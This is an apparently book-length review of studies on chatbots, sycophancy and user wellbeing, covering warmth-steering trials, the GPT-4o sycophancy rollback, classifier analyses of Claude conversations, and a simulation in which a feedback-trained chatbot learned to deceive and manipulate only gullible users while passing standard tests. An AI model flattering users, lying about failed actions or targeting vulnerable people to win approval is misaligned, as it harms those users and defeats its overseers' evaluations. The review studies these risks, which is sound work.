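In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,026 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The chatbot ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available language model, and the researchers varied how "relationship-seeking" it was. The warmest versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user, while the coldest were formal and impersonal.

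They controlled this with a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers. A steering vector is another such list, which researchers add to the model's own numbers at one layer to push its replies in a chosen direction:

steered numbers = model's own numbers + λ × steering vector

Kirk and colleagues trained the vector on thousands of examples that paired a warm reply with a cold one, until adding the vector made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. A multiplier, λ, sets how strongly the vector is applied. Each participant's chatbot had a λ of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, where 0 leaves the model unaltered.

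Users can talk a chatbot out of written instructions, though these would have been simpler than steering. When simulated users asked models to be less friendly, the warmth scores of instructed models fell by about four points on a ten-point scale, while those of strongly steered models changed by less than a quarter of a point.

Steering for warmth also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell people what they want to hear. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 37 per cent at a λ of −1.5 to 89 per cent at 1.5. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of a friendly manner from the effect of being agreed with.

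The table compares participants who had a warm chatbot (λ above 0) with those who had a cold one (λ below 0). Points are percentages of a scale's full range.

| Measure | Warm minus cold | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Likeable, rated after each session | +7.4 points | 5.4 to 9.5 |
| Engaging, rated after each session | +5.4 points | 3.4 to 7.5 |
| Helpful, rated after each session | +0.2 points | −1.9 to 2.3 |
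| Mood after each session | +2.9 points | 1.7 to 4.1 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | −0.02 standard deviations | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.05 standard deviations | −0.04 to 0.13 |

The emotional health score came mainly from questionnaires on wellbeing, depression and anxiety, and the social health score from questionnaires on loneliness and social contact. People liked the warm chatbots more and left the sessions in a slightly better mood, but a month of these sessions had no detectable effect on either score. The upper end of the interval for emotional health was a benefit of about 0.06 standard deviations.

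Participants answered these questionnaires on the last day, after their usual conversation. A company that wanted a warm chatbot to raise the scores could hardly choose a better time, yet they didn't rise. This fits the replications described earlier, in which a good mood barely changed how people judged their lives. The mood advantage had also shrunk by then, so there was less of it to affect the answers.

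The topic of conversation may have mattered more. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss personal and emotional topics and the rest to debate British policy. The emotional-topics group found the chatbot slightly more likeable than the policy group did and relied on it considerably more, by 8.6 points, but their emotional health at the end was 0.09 standard deviations lower.

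Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with a separate sample of 1,506 people who had used the chatbot only once, a month before. The people who debated policy had better emotional health than that sample, and the people who discussed their feelings had about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suggest that emotional conversations took up time people could have spent on something better for them, and did not harm them directly.

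The groups may have answered differently simply because of what they had discussed just before the questionnaire. One group had been talking about its problems and the other about the National Health Service. Gallup's respondents also rated their lives differently depending on the preceding question. In the single-session sample, people answered the follow-up questionnaire without a conversation beforehand, and the topic they had discussed a month earlier made no difference.

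### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure a thing gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues looked for this pattern in their participants.

After the first session, participants rated warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. About half of the change came from lower ratings of the warm chatbots, and the other half from higher ratings of the cold ones. Ratings of single conversations, the usual training signal, therefore measure the warm chatbot's appeal when it is strongest.

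Participants wanted the chatbots more as the weeks passed. Every Friday, they rated how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, which the researchers call separation distress. Separation distress was 6 points higher with warm chatbots. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with the warmer ones. Over the same weeks, people felt less understood by the chatbot and less connected to it.

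Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Some may have been sad that a paid daily routine was ending, since 93 per cent said they had enjoyed the study, but that wouldn't explain why sadness rose faster among users of warmer chatbots.

Because people may misreport their feelings, the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. The pay was fixed, so people who said goodbye spent extra time without extra pay. After a month of conversations, 44 per cent said goodbye, compared with 28 per cent of people who had used the chatbot only once.

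The researchers recruited both samples from the same pool but didn't randomly assign people to the month-long trial or the single session. People who sign up for four weeks of daily conversations may already be more willing to say goodbye to a chatbot. Within the month-long trial, where assignment was random, goodbyes were about as common with warm chatbots as with cold ones. The rate was highest for moderately warm chatbots, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest ones. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious how such a formal chatbot would respond. Nearly 16 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions.

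The researchers also estimated trends in liking and wanting for each person. For 23 per cent of participants, wanting rose while liking fell, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. The figure is exploratory and depends only on the direction of each trend, so a person whose liking fell very slightly counts the same as one who had come to dislike the chatbot. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more useful. Warm chatbots produced one additional person with this pattern for every 20 users, or roughly 26 per cent against 21 per cent.

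Because liking a chatbot and wanting to use it can diverge, frequent visits to the app would not confirm that Ruth's high ratings are sincere, though visits are the easiest behaviour for a company to record. In this trial, warm chatbots increased people's intention to seek AI companionship without improving their wellbeing. Participants who began with poorer social health found the chatbot less engaging than others did, yet said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. Visits would therefore be most misleading for users with poorer social health, who should concern the company most.

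### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, varied how much a chatbot agreed with users while keeping the instructions on tone constant. Their three-week trial had 1,364 American participants. Three groups each discussed personal problems with a different version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 12 sessions, and a fourth group had no chatbot. One version supported whatever the user thought, a neutral version offered several perspectives without taking sides, and a third challenged the user. Language models tend to agree with users, so the researchers had to add a second step that removed approving phrases from the neutral version's replies.

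They also chose topics in which the user was considering or had done something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Agreement can do the most damage in these conversations, so the effects would probably be smaller for someone who mostly asks about recipes.

People who used the flattering version felt better and more understood after sessions than people who used the neutral version. They also found the conversations more helpful and reported a stronger intention to follow the chatbot's advice. The feeling of being understood increased over the three weeks, even though the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions.

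The same people were less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group was, averaging 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. They reported spending as much time with others and felt about as well understood by them. Flattery also made no difference to how readily they accepted that they might be wrong.

The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure, and the difference remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. The effect is small, though, and several other results were null. The group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so it is hard to know how much of the difference came from flattery lowering satisfaction and how much from the neutral chatbot raising it.

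Ibrahim and colleagues think that when people feel effortlessly understood by a chatbot, they come to expect more from other people. The neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. In the flattering group, the gap was only 0.13. This smaller gap statistically accounted for 41 per cent of the effect on satisfaction, but the gap was not randomly assigned, so something else could have caused both the smaller gap and the change in satisfaction.

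Two of their other experiments bear on this explanation. In one, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot and then predicted how a conversation about it with a friend, partner or relative would go. Those who had talked to the flattering version expected to need more effort to be understood, and felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough. The other experiment tested a rival explanation, that flattery makes people think worse of those they have fallen out with. Among 1,099 people, one conversation with the flattering version didn't increase the blame they put on the other person, though repeated conversations might.

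A company that trained its chatbot on users' preferences would probably end up with the flattering version. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice.

### A year with Character.AI

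Three weeks may be too short for people to start seeing less of their friends. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, heavier users reported spending less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing.

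Both links were weak. A user whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. A full standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations of wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the part of the association that runs through time with other people:

0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02 standard deviations

The survey can't show the direction of cause and effect, partly because it measured time with others only in the second round. Someone who lost touch with friends during the year might have become unhappy and turned to a chatbot as a result. Chatbot use in the first round also didn't directly predict wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for earlier wellbeing and chatbot use in the second round.

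Nearly 63 per cent of the original participants didn't return, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Those who returned had tended to report lower wellbeing at the start. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but the different mix of people could account for some of that fall. Zhang and colleagues adjusted their models for the differences they had measured, but this doesn't correct for unmeasured differences.

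Ibrahim and colleagues' finding on social time is more convincing because their trial used random assignment, but it covers only three weeks. The Character.AI survey is better read as a reason to measure time with others for longer, preferably without relying on users' own reports. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an earlier study from much the same team, 237 of the 1,131 Character.AI users surveyed also shared their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages. Such records can replace people's guesses about how much they use a chatbot, though they contain little about how much they see their friends.

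### How the gap would have moved

In both trials, people's opinions of the chatbot did not match how their lives were going. This is good evidence against using people's approval of an assistant to measure their wellbeing. The same problem affects the ratings that companies collect from deployed products.

This is weaker evidence that a gap between self-reported and externally measured wellbeing signals manipulation, because all the participants' answers could be accurate. A person can enjoy a chatbot that does nothing for their loneliness. Almost all the later outcomes were also self-reported, including time spent with others. The goodbye test recorded behaviour, but it measured attachment, which can accompany either a better or a worse life.

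In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots didn't raise people's ratings of their own wellbeing. If informants had also seen no change, the gap between the two would not have changed, and an alarm based on that gap would not have gone off. That would have been the correct result for report inflation, but the alarm would also have missed the growing attachment.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the gap would probably have moved the other way. Suppose a company had treated time spent with others as its outside measure. Compared with the neutral group, satisfaction was lower by 0.20 standard deviations and time with others by 0.03:

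difference in the gap = −0.20 − (−0.03) = −0.17

An alarm triggered only by a widening gap would miss this. A two-sided comparison between groups could detect it, which is a good reason to use one even when inflation is the main worry.

If Ibrahim and colleagues are right that users' standards rise, this is a response shift in the opposite direction from the lowered standards discussed earlier. Ruth gets used to an assistant that understands her at once, and dinner with her sister begins to feel like work. The dinners haven't changed, so her sister sees nothing wrong. An alarm that treats the user's own rating as the suspect one would trust the sister's rating over Ruth's and miss the harm.

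Kirk and colleagues trained their steering vector on examples of warmth, and Ibrahim and colleagues told their model to agree. Neither chatbot was optimized to raise wellbeing scores, so the effects on people's answers about their lives were by-products. If an assistant were rewarded for those answers, training would keep adjusting its behavior until the scores rose. The flat scores in the warmth trial are therefore only limited reassurance.

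### Trials with an outside rater

There seems to be no published trial in which friends or relatives rated the wellbeing of chatbot users. The PEACH coaching trial comes closest, but its informants rated personality. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day trial of the companion app Replika, relied on participants' own survey answers for outcomes such as loneliness and self-esteem. Its researchers also collected conversations from participants who agreed, but waited until the end to ask so that people would use the app naturally.

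Clinicians' ratings are nearly as rare. *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Spytska, 2025) reports a trial with 104 women with anxiety disorders living in active war zones. It compared daily support from a chatbot called Friend with an hour of psychotherapy three times a week. The trial measured anxiety with the Beck inventory, which patients fill in themselves, and the Hamilton scale, which a clinician normally completes after an interview. Anxiety fell in both groups.

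That gives little basis for comparing the two kinds of rating. A clinician using the Hamilton scale relies heavily on what the patient says, so inflated answers could bias both ratings in the same direction. *The use of artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* had no untreated group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. The chatbot may not have been a language model. *Preventing common mental health problems in war-affected populations* describes a Ukrainian chatbot of the same name, possibly the same tool, as a decision tree without AI.

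Psychotherapy researchers had 91 depression trials with both patients' and clinicians' ratings, but reviews of therapy chatbots have far less evidence to draw on. *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots* rates the certainty of the main evidence as low or very low, chiefly because participants knew which treatment they were getting and may have overstated their improvement. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten trials and found a small reduction in depression but no significant reduction in anxiety. It notes that people can easily tell when their treatment is a chatbot.

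*Evidence and Future Directions for Pediatric Health Care Chatbots* includes a study of 10,387 adolescents that involved no caregivers. The teenagers' average score on the WHO-5, a short wellbeing questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, rose from 39 to 54 while they used a chatbot. Some of this large rise could be real, and some could come from teenagers who signed up in a bad week and then recovered. Ratings from parents, who are available and used to answering questionnaires, would have helped show how much had changed at home.

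In dementia care, relatives often have to answer questions about wellbeing for patients who can't. *Conversational AI in Cognitive and Social Training for People with Dementia* reports that caregivers were less distressed after patients had contact with a companion robot. Those ratings measure the caregivers' own distress, so they can't confirm that the patients felt better.

Adding informants to a trial like Ibrahim and colleagues' would not require many more participants. The trial had four roughly equal groups of about 340 people. By the earlier calculation, that is enough to detect a shift of 0.2 standard deviations in the gap if four in five participants had an informant. The participants didn't know which version they had, so their informants wouldn't have known either.

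## User ratings of ChatGPT and Claude set against other evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic let users rate replies from their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Both companies have published cases in which these ratings looked favorable but other evidence did not. Liking a conversation is different from being satisfied with life, so neither case directly tests the gap between self-reported and externally measured wellbeing. But both show how a company behaves when its users' approval conflicts with other evidence.

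### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o, then its default model. The company withdrew it within days because it flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company did not catch these problems before release.

The model is trained partly by reinforcement learning. It writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover such things as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the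 main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 0.25 higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference by 0.10 in favour of the flattering reply (these numbers are invented). With any one change, the candid reply still scores 0.15 higher. With all three, the flattering reply scores 0.05 higher and training starts to reinforce it. Testing the changes one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem.

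OpenAI then reviewed the combined model. Results generally looked good in offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, and in A/B tests, which gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that users preferred this version's replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

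The contrary evidence came from OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk at length with each new model before release. Some of them said this model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have resolved the conflict, so it had to choose between favourable user figures and a few testers' impressions, and it relied on the user figures.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, the company had a specific warning and overruled it.

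The favourable evidence, which included thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies and return visits, all came from users reacting to the same flattery, so one shared error could raise all three measures. The model had also been trained on thumbs-up ratings, so a good score on them partly showed that the training had worked. It had not been trained on the testers' opinions, so these were a held-out measure of its behaviour, though not of anyone's wellbeing.

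OpenAI had some reason to distrust return visits in particular. In a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because unhappy people use chatbots more, but even then, frequent use would be a poor sign that users are doing well.

Users complained as soon as the update was public. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and started restoring an earlier version on Monday.

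Two things may explain why users liked the model in the A/B test but ridiculed it a few days later. An average can hide a minority who strongly dislike something, and those people are the most likely to complain in public. After the release, people could also compare replies, and a compliment means less when everyone else has received it too.

Public complaints are a poor safeguard against anything less obvious than the flattery in OpenAI's April update. OpenAI replaced that update with a version from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had included among the updates he called too sycophantic. An A/B test comparing the two versions could measure only the flattery added in April.

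### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.

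Under that rule, the testers' doubts could have stopped the April update. But the published commitment doesn't specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, so managers who like a model's figures can still decide that a doubt is too vague.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement issued just after the rollback, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it still relies on users' own reports, as do the delayed questionnaires discussed earlier.

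The company also continued to care about how often users returned. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, a less validating model that some users found cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. A company with that goal may treat lower use as a fault in a model even when the model is better for people.

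### Approval of risky conversations with Claude

The OpenAI case relied on a handful of testers' impressions. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a more systematic kind of outside evidence, the text of the conversations. They had language models grade about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for three risks:

- **Distorted beliefs**, as when Claude confirms a user's unfounded suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them.
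- **Distorted values**, as when a user relies on Claude to decide whether they are a good person.
- **Distorted actions**, as when Claude writes a message ending a relationship and the user sends it unchanged.

The researchers graded the potential for these harms because a transcript seldom shows what the user did afterwards. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as routine coding help, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then graded each risk from none to severe. Anthropic estimates that severe potential was rare, occurring in roughly 1 conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for values and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind.

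To learn what users thought of such conversations, the team applied the same classifiers to a separate set of 563,612 conversations that users had rated. Across the whole set, 79.8 per cent of ratings were positive.

| What the classifiers found | Share of thumbs-up ratings |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
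| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Below average |
| Signs that the user had made a value judgement that wasn't their own | Below average |

The last row deserves little weight, because the researchers never found a genuine example on which to check that classifier.

The difference between false beliefs and regretted actions matters most for the gap between self-reported and externally measured wellbeing. Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies that Claude had confirmed, and appeared to end relationships or prepare public announcements as a result. Most still held the belief when the conversation ended. Others sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say the words hadn't been their own. They had realized something was wrong, often because the recipient reacted badly.

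Users can't report a harm they haven't noticed, so ratings will miss more harm when the assistant is more convincing. If an assistant persuades a user that her sister is jealous of her, she may thank it and give it a thumbs-up. If it drafts an angry message to her sister and she sends it, she'll probably realize by the next day that this was a mistake, but a thumbs-up she gave that night would stand unless she went back to change it.

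### How much of the pattern the method builds in

Part of the contrast follows from how the classifiers worked. Signs of a false belief included remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and a user who writes that is likely to press thumbs-up. Signs of a distorted action often included regret, which is likely to come with a thumbs-down.

The ratings of potential harm have a similar problem. Under the instructions for grading distorted beliefs, a conversation was considered less risky if the user pushed back repeatedly. People who argue with a chatbot are probably less pleased with it, so giving their conversations lower risk grades would raise approval among the conversations still graded high-risk, even if nobody preferred being misled.

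We also don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. Someone in a crisis may be grateful for almost any answer. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every topic, so it doesn't arise merely because frustrated programmers pull down the average. But even within a topic such as relationships, people who seek reassurance about a partner may rate differently from people who want help planning a date. Users also choose whether to rate a conversation, so the ratings probably over-represent very good and very bad ones.

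The team came closer to a fair comparison by using a preference model, which scores replies in place of human raters during training. They wrote 360 artificial conversations in which the user invites a distorting reply, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 replies to each. They then picked the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets, which selects more strongly for whatever the preference model scores highly. The share of distorting replies among those picked barely changed as the sets grew.

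Anthropic had trained this preference model to value honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, so it was less of a hazard than raw approval would suggest, but it didn't discourage distortion.

Some of the replies that counted as distorting look harmless. In one example, a tired user who hasn't eaten by one o'clock asks the assistant to decide what to do. The preference model gave 0.838 to a reply that ordered them to eat and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.139 to one that offered much the same advice but left the choice to them. A person who asks for a decision may reasonably prefer to get one. Sharma and colleagues accept that their results could partly reflect a lasting human wish to defer.

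### Approval and risk rose together

The rated conversations also show something close to a widening gap between user satisfaction and the outside measure. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from 75.7 to 83.7 per cent between October 2024 and October 2025. Over roughly the same period, moderate or severe potential for distortion became more common in those conversations, especially after May 2025.

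The rise in risk could have several innocent explanations. One is that as Claude improves, fewer people complain about broken code, so personal conversations make up a larger share of rated conversations. Software's share did fall, but risk also rose within the personal topics, so the changing mix can't explain the whole rise. Users may also have become more willing to talk about their troubles, or more people in difficulty may have started giving ratings.

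The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it built up over months, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared more suddenly. The researchers don't attribute it to any one cause.

It's also unclear whether "manipulation" is the right word. Anthropic notes that users usually asked for these replies, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and that Claude went along with them. It concludes that making the model less sycophantic is necessary but won't be enough. An assistant can therefore widen the gap between self-reported and externally measured wellbeing without steering anyone, by giving people what they ask for.

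### Transcripts as an outside measure

Unlike informants and wearables, a transcript classifier can cover users who live alone and own no tracker, and it requires no extra effort from anyone. But it uses only the text of the conversation. If a user writes that her sister never calls but has missed three calls from her sister, the classifier has no record of those calls. Her rating and the classifier's grade can then both be wrong because both rely on her account.

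Sharma and colleagues also graded each conversation separately, so they could miss a user's growing reliance over eight weeks if each conversation looked harmless on its own. They used one Claude model to grade conversations with others. If the models share a blind spot, perhaps about which advice is too confident, the grader may fail to flag the same replies that misled the user.

In the small accuracy checks, a person graded 50 conversations on seven scales, covering the three risks and four related factors such as the user's vulnerability. The classifier gave the same grade 74 per cent of the time and came within one step 96 per cent of the time. That is reasonable agreement for this kind of judgement, but it can't show how often the classifier is wrong about rare events.

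The classifier graded about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations as having severe potential to distort beliefs. If it had wrongly given that grade to just 0.7 per cent of the 110,233 conversations it read, about 770 of the 1,140 would be mistakes. A sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate that low. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise.

### Whether text-based detectors track changes in belief

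A classifier that grades text accurately might still not show how the text affected the reader. To test this, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, had 1,035 British and American adults ask GPT-4o for everyday advice. In some conversations the model had a hidden incentive, such as making the user more dependent on it or selling them something. In others its hidden aim was to benefit the user, and in the rest it had no hidden aim. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with a related statement, from 0 to 100. For instance, someone who asked about loneliness rated whether AI can provide emotional support.

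Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting moves in either direction. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the hidden incentive was harmful.

The researchers then applied nine scores from earlier work on manipulation, deception and persuasion to the transcripts. Eight were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs had changed, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in belief change.

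The test was somewhat hard on the detectors because it counted the size of a change and ignored its direction. Suppose an honest conversation would have lowered someone's belief by ten points and a manipulative one raises it by ten. The manipulation has made a difference of 20 points, but the test counts a change of ten either way. Good advice can also change people's minds a great deal. Shen and colleagues don't claim that the detectors fail at their intended task of recognising manipulative language, which is hard even for people. When two trained annotators rated 17 conversations for manipulation on a five-point scale, they gave the same score only 35 per cent of the time.

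Asking language models to predict each person's second rating worked better. The models were given the transcript, the statement and the person's first rating. Assuming that nobody's belief changed gives an average error of 15.7 points, which is the average change. The table compares the models' average errors with that baseline.

| Prediction | Correlation with actual change | Average error in points |
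|---|---|---|
| No change for anyone | none | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |

The models predicted to some extent whose ratings would rise and whose would fall. But only GPT-4o had a clearly lower average error than a prediction of no change, and the difference was less than a point and a half. Some of the correlation between predicted and actual changes may come from the first rating rather than the conversation, since a person who starts at 95 has little room to go up. Giving the models each person's age, personality scores and values made little difference, except for DeepSeek, whose correlation rose to 0.42.

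Shen and colleagues measured beliefs immediately after one short conversation, so they can't show whether the changes lasted. They also didn't test the classifiers used on the Claude conversations, which targeted confirmed delusions and delegated decisions more than persuasive tricks. Those classifiers may do better, but to find out, someone would have to compare their grades with users' beliefs before and after the conversations.

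A measure that is weak for individuals can still help to compare thousands of users on two versions of an assistant, as the sleep data did, but only if its errors are about the same for both versions. Llama overestimated belief change more when the chatbot had a harmful incentive, which would exaggerate the difference between a harmful version and a harmless one. A classifier with the opposite fault could hide that difference, however many conversations it classified. Before relying on a classifier, a company should therefore ask a sample of each version's users about their beliefs directly and check that the classifier is equally accurate for both versions.

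## A chatbot that learns to manipulate only a few users

Comparing the average gap between self-reported and measured wellbeing under two versions of an assistant works best when the worse version affects many people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a chatbot in simulation to win users' approval. It learned to manipulate only the 2 per cent of users who rewarded manipulation, and it behaved properly with the rest.

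### The training loop

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. No real people took part. Another language model wrote about 130,000 opening situations, and each round of training then had four steps:

1. The chatbot talks to simulated users, each in a new situation.
2. A language model playing the user rates the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10.
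3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes replies like the first set more likely and replies like the second set less likely. The updated chatbot begins the next round.

The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising. A company could run the same loop on real thumbs-up data, which it can collect for free.

In the first experiment, every simulated user could be won over by harmful means. Williams and colleagues call such users "gameable". The table gives the average ratings in the four settings.

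| Setting | What happens | What the chatbot learned | Rating before | Rating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants approval for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the plan | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice | The user hesitates over something risky, such as skipping medication | To leave out the dangers | 8.35 | 9.50 |
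| Politics | The user hints at a political view and asks for the chatbot's | To agree strongly, however extreme the view | 6.76 | 9.62 |

Before training, almost all replies were harmless, apart from some in the advice setting. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The same happened with three of Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters.

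The booking result doesn't depend on the user being especially vulnerable, because no user can see that the tool failed. Someone who believes on Tuesday that she has a table for Friday has good reason to be pleased. A follow-up question on Saturday would reveal that the chatbot lied.

### Only 2 per cent of users

In therapy, many people prefer a difficult truth to approval of something they know is bad for them. The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into gameable users, who still rated approval highly, and others, who rated honest support highly.

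The chatbot could read short notes about each user, like an assistant's memory of earlier conversations. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot's advice, and the others as independent. Nothing in them revealed how the user would rate a reply, so the chatbot had to learn that from the ratings.

The researchers illustrated this with two versions of a restaurant owner called Mateo, who shouts at his staff and his wife and wants to stop. Both versions sent the chatbot the same message. When the notes described Mateo as open to feedback, the trained chatbot praised his courage and offered to explore the causes of his anger. When they described him as believing the chatbot was always right, it told him his family and staff were weak and he should yell more often.

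The ratings explain why training led to this. The last column is calculated for a population in which 2 per cent of users are gameable.

| Chatbot | Gameable users | Other users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 | 6.74 |
| Trained on gameable users only | 8.61 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Trained on the 2 per cent mix | 6.50 | 7.14 | 7.13 |

A chatbot that encouraged everyone's worst habits would please a few users and appal the rest. It would get the highest average score by telling the two groups apart and encouraging bad habits only in the first. A company tracking that average would see a modest rise of 0.39 points, nearly nine-tenths of it from users the chatbot was treating well.

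The team's blog summary, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs*, reports that the harm to gameable users barely changed as they became rarer. It suggests that the number of examples matters more than the proportion, and a company with millions of users would have plenty of examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) likewise found that a little malicious feedback from ordinary users was enough to spread false information through a model's answers.

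The cue could also be arbitrary. In one variation, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had learned to target gullible users.

The chatbot targeted gameable users less accurately when they were hard to tell apart from other users. In those variations, half of the users were gameable. About 75 per cent of conversations with them were harmful, as were 20 per cent of conversations with everyone else. Poor targeting spreads the harm to more people, which should make the harm easier to notice.

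### Standard tests and attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues gave the trained chatbots three standard tests. Two measure sycophancy, one by how much a model changes its answers to suit the user and the other by how much more it praises work that the user likes or wrote. The third measures toxicity. The model tries to complete each sentence 25 times, and its score is the share of sentences for which at least one attempt is toxic. Lower scores are better.

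| Therapy chatbot | Changed answers | Extra praise | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 2 per cent gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| All gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Safety examples mixed into training | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The chatbot that manipulated 2 per cent of its users scored slightly better than the original. The test questions didn't include notes about a gullible user, so they never triggered the behaviour. A reader of the blog summary asked whether a company could run such tests with each user's stored memory included. A team member replied that this would be cheap enough to do periodically and would probably catch some of the harm, but not all.

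The last row is more worrying. Mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the training data. It did improve the test scores, so a company could easily have concluded that the problem was solved.

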